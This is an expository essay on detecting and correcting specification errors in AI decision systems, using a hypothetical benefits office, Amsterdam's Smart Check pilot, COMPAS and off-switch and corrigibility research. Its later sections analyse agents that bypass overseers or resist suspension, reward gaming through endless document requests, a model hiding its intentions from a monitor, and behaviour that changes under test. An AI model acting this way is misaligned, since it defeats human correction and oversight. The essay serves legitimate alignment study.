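Ex post weighting had a lower weighted loss than weighted training at every stage of training and in all five runs, even though weighted training minimises that loss. On average, its best weighted loss was 0.749, compared with 0.805 for weighted training, a reduction of about 7 per cent. For three other chest conditions, the reductions were between 1.4 and 6.2 per cent. In two tests on everyday photographs, where a different kind of network had to prioritise cats or maple trees, they were 27 and 15 per cent.

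Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two effects of the loss. It determines which answer the network should give and how much the network gains from learning more about each image. The formula shows how these effects can conflict. With the weights, the best prediction is 92 per cent for a patient with a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and 99 per cent for one with a 50 per cent chance. Because these predictions are nearly the same, the network gains little in weighted training from learning to tell the two patients apart.

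The practical benefit was smaller than the change in loss. When the researchers scored the final diagnoses instead of the probabilities, ex post weighting improved the pneumonia result by 5.8 per cent but made no difference on average for two of the other chest conditions. The trade-off still has to be applied either during training or afterwards, because ordinary training with no later adjustment did much worse than weighted training. The study covers only classification, mostly with a very lopsided ratio, and leaves out fairness, drift and systems that take a sequence of actions. Under the theory, weighting during training could also help where the first stages of learning are very easy.

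The finding favours training the benefits office's model on caseworkers' decisions with an ordinary loss and setting the threshold to reflect the nine-to-one judgement. If parliament later decides that wrongful stops are even worse than that ratio implies, the office can change the threshold without retraining the model.

### Testing and releasing the new version

Before deploying the new model, the office can compare it with the old one on the claims where they disagree. Suppose the new model is right about 240 of 300 such claims in a month and the old one about 60. The new model makes 180 fewer mistakes, reducing the monthly total from 500 to 320. The 60 new mistakes deserve as much attention as the improvement. If 45 of them involve single parents, the office has replaced one specification error with another.

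The office can then let the new version decide a randomly chosen 5 per cent of claims, or 500 a month, while caseworkers and the temporary fallback handle the rest. Random assignment makes the two groups of claimants comparable, so a difference in results probably comes from the model. The office should decide in advance how many wrongful stops will lead it to halt the release, because a team that has spent a year on a correction will be reluctant to call it a failure.

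### Finding and repairing past decisions

Correcting the model does not help the people it has already treated wrongly. If the error lasted two years, the office stopped 19,200 claims, 4,800 of them wrongly, and most of the people affected may never have appealed. Waiting for complaints would miss those people, so the office has to search its own files for them.

Caseworkers can use the pattern that revealed the error to find the wrongful stops. Half of the stopped claims, 9,600, came from people with uneven pay, and 3,840 of these (four in ten) were stopped wrongly. Caseworkers should review these files first, but they also need to review the other half, where 960 claims (one in ten) were stopped wrongly. The new model can help to put the files in order, but a person should decide each claim from the evidence, because the new model may be wrong about some of the same claims as the old one.

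For each wrongful stop, the office pays what it owes and tells the claimant what went wrong, without making the claimant apply. It also has to send a correction to everyone who received the decision, including the housing department if the office had reported the fruit picker there as a suspected fraudster. Back payments will not undo an eviction, so some people will also need compensation. The office should correct the old decisions in its training data, or the next model will learn them again.

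The error also led the office to pay people like the landlord. To recover that money, the office needs evidence about each person. Robodebt shows the danger of calculating debts from a general pattern instead.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government tried to correct a welfare model before putting it into full use, and the attempt is unusually well documented. The model, Smart Check, predicted which welfare applications were "investigation worthy". The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more faulty applications among those it did investigate, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, obtained the code and documents and spent eight months testing the model.

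Smart Check scored applicants using 15 facts about each, excluding gender and ethnic background. Anyone with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit the home. The model did not reject anybody itself. Its training labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding who was worth investigating involved subjective judgement. The training data also differed from the population the model would score, because more than half of the past cases were labelled worth investigating, while staff flagged only about 7 per cent of the city's welfare population.

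The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Whether the model was fair depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
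| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise across groups the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

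To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among the cases with the label, and did the opposite among the cases without it. This amounts to a change in the loss, since the label stayed the same. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. However, full-time parents, whom the model had already been more likely to flag wrongly, became more disadvantaged relative to other applicants.

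The results looked good enough for a pilot. The city wrote in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than a staff member could. From June to August 2023, the model scored every new application, and this time real investigations followed.

The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city also carried out more investigations instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced it was abandoning the project.

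Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which is what one would expect from the training data. If half of the training cases deserve investigation but only 7 per cent of real applications do, and the two sets are otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real chance of about 9 per cent. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations. Nobody has explained the reversed bias. The weights may have suited the older applications but not the applicants of 2023. The journalists could not check this because they had only totals for each group, calculated by the city. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

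The city deserves credit for running a pilot, measuring what it had said it cared about, and stopping. Its main mistake in the pilot was letting the model completely replace the old process. If it had still sent a random share of applications to caseworkers, it could have seen whether women were worse off under the model than under the old process. It also never replaced a label it knew was subjective.

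Sometimes the right correction is to abandon the model. Another entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register describes a model that chose benefit recipients for re-examination. An investigation could not rule out that information such as language skills revealed people's origins, and the municipality stopped work on an improved version.

### A correction is a new specification

Smart Check's second version needed its own monitoring because its new objective had effects that tests on old applications had not shown. A corrected objective may be much closer to the intended one and still fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a slight error in a reward can cause such a failure if the error rewards a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself.

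Suppose the benefits office rewards an agent with 20 points for each claim it decides correctly, and somebody adds 1 point for each request for a missing document, since good decisions need documents. Deciding a claim properly takes 40 steps, so an agent that does its job earns half a point per step. An agent that requests documents forever earns 1 point per step. The reward for decisions is correct, and the error is only 1 point per document request, but the agent that earns the most never decides a claim.

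### Treating the written objective as evidence

The steps so far rely on people to notice that an objective is wrong. Some researchers want to build systems that allow for this possibility from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. Designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind, so it is much better evidence about what they want in those situations than in others.

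Their formula gives the probability that *w* is the true reward, after the system has seen the written reward *w̃* and the training environment *M̃*:

P(*w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability of *w* before the system uses the written reward. φ̃ describes the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, so *w*·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if *w* were the true reward. β is higher for a more careful designer. Z(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so the result compares the written reward with the alternatives.

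Suppose the benefits office trains an agent only on claims from people with steady pay, and writes a reward for stopping claims in which any month's income exceeds a twelfth of the yearly limit. The agent assigns a prior probability of one third to each of three possible true aims: apply the limit monthly, apply it yearly, or pay everybody. The office could have written either the monthly reward or one for paying everybody. For steady earners, the monthly and yearly tests always agree, so the behaviour that the monthly reward produces is worth, say, 2 points under either of those aims, and paying everybody is worth 0. If the true aim is to pay everybody, the values are reversed.

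With β = 1, the probability that the office would write the monthly reward is *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or 0.88, if it wants either the monthly or the yearly test, and 0.12 if it wants to pay everybody. The formula then gives probabilities of 0.47 for the monthly test, 0.47 for the yearly test and 0.06 for paying everybody. The agent has learned that the office wants to enforce a limit, but not whether the limit is monthly or yearly. When the fruit picker's claim arrives, the two tests give different results, so the agent can refer the claim to a caseworker.

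Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated world where a robot had to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer had forgotten about lava, which appeared only after training. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot that used the method and planned for the worst of the plausible rewards mostly avoided it. Both robots did worse when they had to classify the terrain first and could mistake lava for the target.

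Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, so *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) suggests asking the designer instead. This method needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. The paper notes that it also needs a prior over that list and a practical way to update that prior.

Inverse reward design works better for omissions than for mistakes the designer made consistently. The benefits office's real training data included many fruit pickers, labeled as cases where payments should stop. The method would treat those labels as evidence that the office meant to stop the payments.

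### When a system has reason to accept correction

The office's current model only scores claims, so it cannot interfere with a correction, but an agent with access to email and databases might. If the agent's reward counts closed claims, it may earn more by avoiding suspension, because a suspension reduces the number it closes.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this problem with a robot that aims to serve a person but is uncertain what that person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

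Suppose an agent is about to send letters ending a group of people's payments. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the letters being right and 0.4 to their being wrong. Sending them is worth +10 if they are right and −10 if they are wrong. Switching off is worth 0.

- If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it defers to a perfect overseer, she allows the right letters and blocks the wrong ones, so the value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
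- If the overseer errs at rate *e* in both situations, the value is 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

Deferring is better than acting when 6 − 10*e* is more than 2, which means that *e* is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that expects its action to do good should defer to anyone less likely to err than itself.

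The original paper proves that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains if the action might turn out either good or bad. The paper models imperfect people as more likely to err when little is at stake. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses yes-or-no probabilities like those above. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error.

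Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty about its objective matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

Average error rates can also be misleading when the overseer errs on the same cases as the agent. Suppose the wrong letters all concern uneven pay, and the overseer, a former investigator, allows every letter. Deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, the same as acting without her. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid her review, but the review does not help the fruit picker.

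### The objection from wrong prior beliefs

The agent's willingness to defer depends on its estimate of its own fallibility, which its builders may also get wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the set of rewards the system considers removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game.)

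This can happen with the numbers above. Suppose the true chance that the letters are right is 0.6, but a design mistake makes the agent estimate it at 0.99. The overseer errs 10 per cent of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 8.9, so it bypasses her. The true values are 2 for acting and 5 for deferring. If the design assigns zero probability to the possibility that people with uneven pay are entitled, the specification error disables the mechanism for correcting it, because the agent will treat every reversal as the overseer's mistake and never change its estimate.

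Carey therefore argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest of the design is wrong.

One response is to design the system so that its errors make it more obedient, not less. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys too little, while one whose model includes irrelevant extras obeys more. It recommends giving robots the more complex model. For the benefits agent, that would mean treating pay patterns, seasonal work and late payslips as things that might matter, even if some turn out not to. This makes Carey's failure less likely, but nobody can list every consideration. Obedience can also make a robot less useful, because a robot that understands what people want can serve them better than one that follows every mistaken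 order.

Other methods try to make correction independent of what the system has learned about human wishes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to alter any goal so that a system accepts updates to it. It criticizes the off-switch result for assuming a system that already tries to serve human interests, since building such a system is an unsolved problem. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes older methods that make a system indifferent to shutdown, or make it behave as if shutdown would never happen. These do not rely on an accurate estimate of human wishes, but they give the system no reason to seek correction.

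A system may also stop deferring because it has learned all it can from people. This does little harm if it has learned the right objective, but if it started from a wrong set of possibilities, it may settle on a wrong answer with great confidence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related limit that the off-switch paper acknowledged: a system with another source of the same information might disable the switch, learn from that source and only then decide.

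Even without wrong priors, private information can give a system new reasons to avoid being switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can happen when the person and the system each see only part of the situation. For example, a benefits agent that has read bank records the caseworker cannot open might expect her to block a correct letter. An AI can always defer to a rational person who knows everything relevant, which suggests sharing the system's information with the person. Showing the caseworker the bank records would improve her decisions and remove the agent's reason to bypass her.

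### Updating an objective again and again

Even a system that accepts every correction may need many of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers objectives that cover only some of the things people care about, when all of those things compete for limited resources. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, a system that keeps optimising any such objective eventually leaves people worse off than when it started. The system improves the things its objective covers by taking resources from the things it omits, and if the omitted things can fall far enough, the loss has no limit.

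One example is a website that ranks posts, whose designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement, and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designers can measure revenue and engagement more easily, so they optimise only those.

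| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Later | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, because revenue and engagement are low and can be increased with little harm. Past a certain point, each further gain does more harm than good. A designer who judged the objective by the early results would have approved it.

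A person can correct a wrong objective by changing it before it starts to do harm. In the model, a person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the system off. These inspections alone guarantee nothing, because the system might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue between two of them. The safest choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system reduces an omitted quantity only as far as doing so improves its result on the objective.

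With that assumption, the person can guarantee an improvement at each step by putting into the objective the things that currently give the most benefit per unit of resources. On the website, these are initially revenue and engagement. At the best point, all four things give equal benefit per unit of resources, and the person can no longer guarantee an improvement. The system must also change the world only a little between inspections, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective, which is the problem the off-switch game addresses.

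If the system can also hold everything outside its current objective constant, repeated updating leads to the best outcome. This condition is hard to meet because designers would have to protect things they have not thought to list. The person in the model also knows what matters and can see how much of it is left, while a real owner has only an imperfect reference standard.

The requirement about speed is easier to apply. If the benefits office retrains its model every week but checks the results against caseworkers' decisions only once a year, the model can go through about 50 versions before anyone can correct its objective. The office should either check more often or retrain less often.

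## Who says what was intended, and who checks the overseers?

Almost every check and correction described so far depends on caseworkers who decide claims afresh. But other people wrote the instructions they follow and chose the evidence they collect. If the instructions are wrong, the sample can make a faulty model look sound or a sound one look faulty, and retraining on the caseworkers' decisions will build the mistake into the next version.

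### The regress argument

A sceptic could turn this worry into an argument that nobody can detect a specification error with confidence:

1. To detect a specification error, the office has to compare the model's decisions with a reference standard.
2. A reference standard is itself a specification, because somebody had to settle what counts as a right decision.
3. Any specification can differ from the intended objective.
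4. So the office needs another standard to check the reference standard, a further one to check that, and so on without end.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a similar point about language models. Developers train them with reward models, examples of preferred answers or written principles, and each of these can fail to capture what people want.

The office can sometimes find an error with much less than a full standard. The charity's pair of invented claims relies only on the principle that the same yearly income gives the same entitlement, whether pay is steady or uneven. That principle could also be wrong, but it is much easier to check than the whole of benefit law.

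A judgement about one case is also probably not a specification in the same sense as a rule for every case. An official who writes a rule has to foresee all the claims it will cover, but a caseworker judging the fruit picker's claim needs only his payslips and the yearly limit. Her mistakes also do less damage, because a misjudged file makes one answer in the sample wrong, while a bad line in a rule affects every claim it covers.

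This advantage shrinks if the caseworkers share a habit, as the investigators did, or if they cannot get the evidence, as in the landlord's case.

Any specification can be wrong, but the sceptic's argument holds only if the standard is wrong about the same claims as the model. The office can investigate this by having two teams separately review the same 1,000 decisions. Caseworkers check payslips and bank statements, while welfare advisers from outside the office interview the claimants. Suppose the caseworkers find 40 wrong decisions and the advisers find 30, including 24 that the caseworkers also found. The caseworkers therefore seem to catch 80 per cent of wrong decisions, which suggests a total of 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way.

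The teams also have to explain the 22 wrong decisions that only one of them found. Suppose the caseworkers missed six because they followed instructions to count loans from relatives as income, but the benefit rules exclude such loans. The office has then found an error in its reference standard by comparing two imperfect checks.

The estimate of 50 assumes that the teams miss cases independently. If another 20 people take undeclared rent in cash and neither team can trace it, the true total is 70, but the estimate stays at 50. Language models whose errors coincide pose the same problem.

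The regress argument shows that no reference standard is beyond doubt. In practice, the chain of checks ends with someone with the authority to decide, such as an appeal court. A court can settle what the law requires, but the law often leaves open which of several reasonable standards an office should apply.

### When two fair standards disagree

COMPAS is an American tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of defendants rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

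Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that both findings can hold at once, and usually must. Her identity links four quantities for any group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates as low risk, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates as high risk.

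The same identity applies to benefit claims. Suppose the office runs a model on 1,000 doubtful claims from each of two districts, East and West. Half of the claimants in East are not entitled, compared with 30 per cent in West. The model has a predictive value of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both districts.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who are not entitled | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, how many the model stops | 350 | 210 |
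| Of these, how many it misses | 150 (30%) | 90 (30%) |
| Claimants who are entitled | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, how many it wrongly stops | 150 (30%) | 90 (13%) |
| Share of all stops that are right | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |

This model will pass a monitor that compares how reliable the stops are, but it will fail one that compares how often entitled people lose their payments, because 30 per cent of them do in East and 13 per cent in West. Both monitors use the same records, and both results are correct.

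Adjusting the model cannot satisfy every standard as long as the base rates differ and some stops are wrong. If the office requires a predictive value of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 13 per cent in both districts, the identity gives a miss rate of 70 per cent in East. A more accurate model, with a predictive value of 0.9 and a miss rate of 0.1 in both districts, would lower the false-positive rates to 10 per cent in East and 4.3 per cent in West. Fewer people would be harmed, but the rate in East would still be 2.3 times the rate in West.

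Chouldechova used ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In these data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended within two years. If predictive values and miss rates had both been equal across the two groups, the false-positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

Before choosing between standards, an overseer should ask where the base rates come from. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, records of reoffending will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Similarly, the benefits office should take its base rates from the random sample rather than from the investigators' cuts, which wrongly count many fruit pickers as not entitled.

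Even with accurate base rates, somebody has to decide which error rate matters more. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that a tool's effect depends on its use. If a high score brings a penalty, false positives do direct harm. In her simplest model, the average difference in penalty between the two groups' non-reoffenders is the difference in their false-positive rates multiplied by the gap between the harsh and the lenient penalty. Suppose a wrongful stop costs a household £900 before somebody corrects it. Entitled claimants then lose £270 on average in East and £116 in West, a difference of £154. But if a high score brings extra help, as with some tools that probation staff use, the miss rate may matter more because it is the share of people needing help who do not get it.

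The law can narrow the choice too. If the office has to prove that a claimant is not entitled, that is a reason to give wrongful stops more weight, but reasonable people will still disagree about how much more. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. With a ratio of 2.6, it makes sense to treat anyone with more than a 28 per cent chance of reoffending as high risk. With a ratio of 15, the threshold drops to about 6 per cent. A statistician can calculate the threshold for each ratio but has no special authority to choose the ratio.

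### Decisions that nobody had made

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give reasons to think that part of the intended objective may not exist yet. So far we have assumed that it exists and that overseers may describe it badly. The paper compares an AI system's reward with a contract. An ideal contract would state what each party owes the other in every possible situation, but nobody can write one because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

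Reward designers face similar limits, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Leaving a gap is sometimes even sensible. The parties to a contract may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or prefer to let a judge with better information fill it later.

One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person whose contract covered only boxes would walk round the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for breaking it or dismiss her, and that most people would think this fair. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms.

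Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that can work out how a particular community would fill the gap, rather than systems that engineers program with a fixed list of these terms. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contained equipment for trauma patients, and wrong again if those patients regarded the vase as sacred. They offer this as a research agenda and have not built such a system. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models. A complete contract for a chatbot would have to set the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt, and nobody can list them all.

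The benefits office will meet gaps too. Suppose neighbours raise £3,000 online for a claimant whose house has burned down. The gift brings her total for the year to £21,000, above the £20,000 limit, and the model stops her payments. The law counts "income" towards the limit, but neither parliament nor any court has considered gifts of this kind. The law is meant both to support people in need and to treat people with the same amount of money alike. Those purposes conflict here, so they don't settle whether the gift should count.

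If a tribunal later rules that such gifts do not count, the office should change the model and repay her. But its engineers built a system that decided whether the gifts count before anyone else had, whereas with the fruit picker, who was within the legal limit, they got an existing rule wrong.

Großmann sees a danger in filling gaps afterwards, because people who know the outcome can easily reconstruct an intention that makes almost any harm count as "unintended". Courts try to avoid this in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time. Großmann wants people to judge AI systems the same way, against a target fixed in advance. But applied strictly, that test would let the office excuse any harm it had failed to think about.

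Dated records would address much of this concern. If the office writes down its intended objective before release and adds each later ruling with its date, anyone can see whether a wrong decision broke a rule that already existed. If it did, the design is at fault. If the rule came later, the case shows where the office needed a ruling, though the claimant may still deserve repayment.

Caseworkers who review the monthly sample also need a third answer besides "right" and "wrong", for claims that the rules do not settle. Suppose a sample of 200 contains two clear wrongful stops and three unsettled ones. If the caseworkers have to mark every claim right or wrong, they could report anywhere from two to five wrongful stops, and the office takes action at five. Unsettled claims should instead go to a named official who can obtain a ruling.

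A system can also change the standard that people use to judge it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Caseworkers who see the model's predictions for years may come to find uneven pay suspicious. Their decisions on the sample would then agree with the model more often, even though the model had not improved. The office could test for this by asking caseworkers to decide the same 50 old files every year, without telling them the earlier answers.

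### Asking the public before the system is in use

Somebody has to choose between conflicting standards and fill the gaps in them. In 2025 Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process, instead of trying to find one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming such a set exists, but objects that people then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

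Green's survey found little evidence that reviewers of individual decisions can provide the protection governments promise. Green proposes institutional oversight, under which a government agency would have to justify its plan in a written report and obtain public approval before using an algorithm for important decisions.

The report has to show that the use does not cross a red line. For Green, police use of facial recognition would cross one. The report also has to assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm is trustworthy if it is accurate and fair, if outsiders can examine its code and training data, and if the outcome it predicts is a valid measure of what matters. Decisions with higher stakes need stronger evidence.

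| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm deserves little trust | Mostly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| The algorithm deserves trust | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide; the algorithm helps where rigorous research shows a benefit |

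Benefit entitlement mostly follows fixed rules, so deciding it takes fairly little discretion. But the office's model predicts investigators' cuts, which are a poor measure of entitlement. This combination puts the case in the top left of the table, where people should decide unless research shows that the model improves their decisions. Green wants the agency to do this research in a laboratory before release, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the tool. The agency also has to plan how it will monitor the staff afterwards.

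Green points to existing procedures for involving the public. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department that wants to use surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects. The City Council discusses the report at a public meeting and then approves or rejects the plan. American federal agencies already publish proposed regulations, invite comments and explain how the final version takes them into account, and courts often check whether they did so. Green would extend this procedure to algorithms.

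A process like this could have caught the benefits office's error. If the report had stated that the model predicts which claims an investigator would have cut, a farm workers' union could have objected before the first payment stopped. The report would also make it harder for managers to blame a caseworker for a system the managers themselves chose.

The obvious weakness is that some groups are more likely to take part than others, and Green admits that securing robust public participation remains an open challenge. Seasonal workers are unlikely to read a consultation notice, but software companies and well-funded campaigns will. Großmann adds that AI makes it easy to submit hundreds of comments, which could overwhelm a procedure designed for people. The office might do better to pay a random sample of claimants to attend hearings.

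Approval also comes before the system is used, when nobody has yet thought of cases like the fundraiser for the burned-down house. Green requires monitoring afterwards, but the vote happens only once. An approval that expired after two years, or whenever the office changed the label or the fairness measure, would fit the incomplete-contracts view better.

A majority can also knowingly approve an unfair objective. A council might vote for a monthly income test that saves money but harms a few hundred seasonal workers. Red lines and courts give those workers some protection, but only if someone has already recognised the harm as a violation of their rights.

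Green's case rests on argument and on the example of similar procedures, so it is uncertain how many faulty objectives public review would catch. But public review does help answer the regress argument, because councillors, though they make mistakes, are unlikely to share the investigators' particular habits, and voters can replace them.

### When the overseers' measure becomes a target

Whoever sets the standard will want to know whether the office meets it, and managers who are held responsible for a figure have a reason to improve it in the easiest way they can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two examples from economics. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Mechanics who are rewarded for completed repairs have a reason to recommend repairs that a car does not need.

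Suppose 36 of the 40 appeals against the benefits office each month succeed, and the ministry tells managers to cut the reversal rate from 90 to 50 per cent. The managers pick out 32 appeals that are bound to succeed and restore those payments before the hearing. The tribunal hears the other eight and allows four. The managers have met the target, but the model still wrongly stops 200 claims a month, and the 164 people who never appealed are no better off. The 32 get their money sooner, but the tribunal no longer sees most of the evidence that something is wrong.

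Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that if an important part of a job is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward for the part that is easy to measure. The ministry could apply this by using the reversal rate to look for errors but leaving it out of managers' performance reviews. It should also give the random sample to a team whose pay and promotion do not depend on what the sample shows. If that team draws the sample after the model has made its decisions, managers can't give the sampled claims special treatment.

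AI systems can also distort measurements, as OpenAI's model did when it learned to hide its intentions from a monitor. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that their scores partly reflected an awareness of being tested.

This is in tension with Green's proposal, because the public needs to know what overseers measure, but anyone who knows the exact test can prepare for it. Overseers can reduce this tension by publishing the measure and the results but keeping individual test cases secret until after they use them.

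### Can a monitor decide whether an action will cause harm?

Under the heading "Monitoring Cannot Reliably Detect Harm", Großmann makes the more fundamental objection that, for sufficiently expressive systems, it is undecidable at runtime whether an action will cause harm. This means that no program can answer the question correctly in every case within a finite time. Großmann bases this claim on a proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

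1. Suppose there were a program called Harm that could examine any program and any input, and always tell correctly whether running the two together would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if *T* ever finishes, carries out a harmful operation.
3. The new program does harm if and only if *T* finishes.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* finishes. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can work this out for every *T* and *I*, so Harm cannot exist.

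Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds. They assume that it can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. Under those assumptions, no single procedure can contain every such system without ever making a mistake.

The theorem leaves open whether a monitor can judge a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can see what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary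 programs, but accepts that complex systems may be hard to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers get around undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers with some errors, or by restricting which programs and inputs they allow. Engineers have used such restrictions to verify train-scheduling software. Alfonseca and colleagues consider these restrictions useless for a superintelligence that must deal with the whole world, but a benefits model has a far narrower task.

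Großmann's wording also goes beyond the theorem, which concerns predicting harm from a program and its input. A runtime monitor may not need to predict as much. In the proof's example, it could let *T* run and block the harmful operation if the program reached it, without knowing in advance whether *T* would finish. This works only if the monitor can recognise the operation as harmful and block it in time.

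Computer security has a more precise account of what such monitors can do. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, identifies the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, the sequence of the system's actions must be enough to tell whether it has complied, and a run that complies must not contain a violation at any earlier point. The benefits office can test its own policies against these conditions:

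| Policy | Can a monitor enforce it by watching and blocking actions? |
|---|---|
| Never send a stop letter if recorded income for the past year is within the limit | Yes, if the monitor can read the income record |
| Decide every claim eventually | No, because a late decision is always still possible |
| Never leave a claim undecided after 30 days unless a caseworker has taken it over | Yes, if the monitor can stop the system and hand the claim over on day 30 |
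| Never stop payments to anyone who is in fact entitled | No, because the record may be wrong or incomplete |

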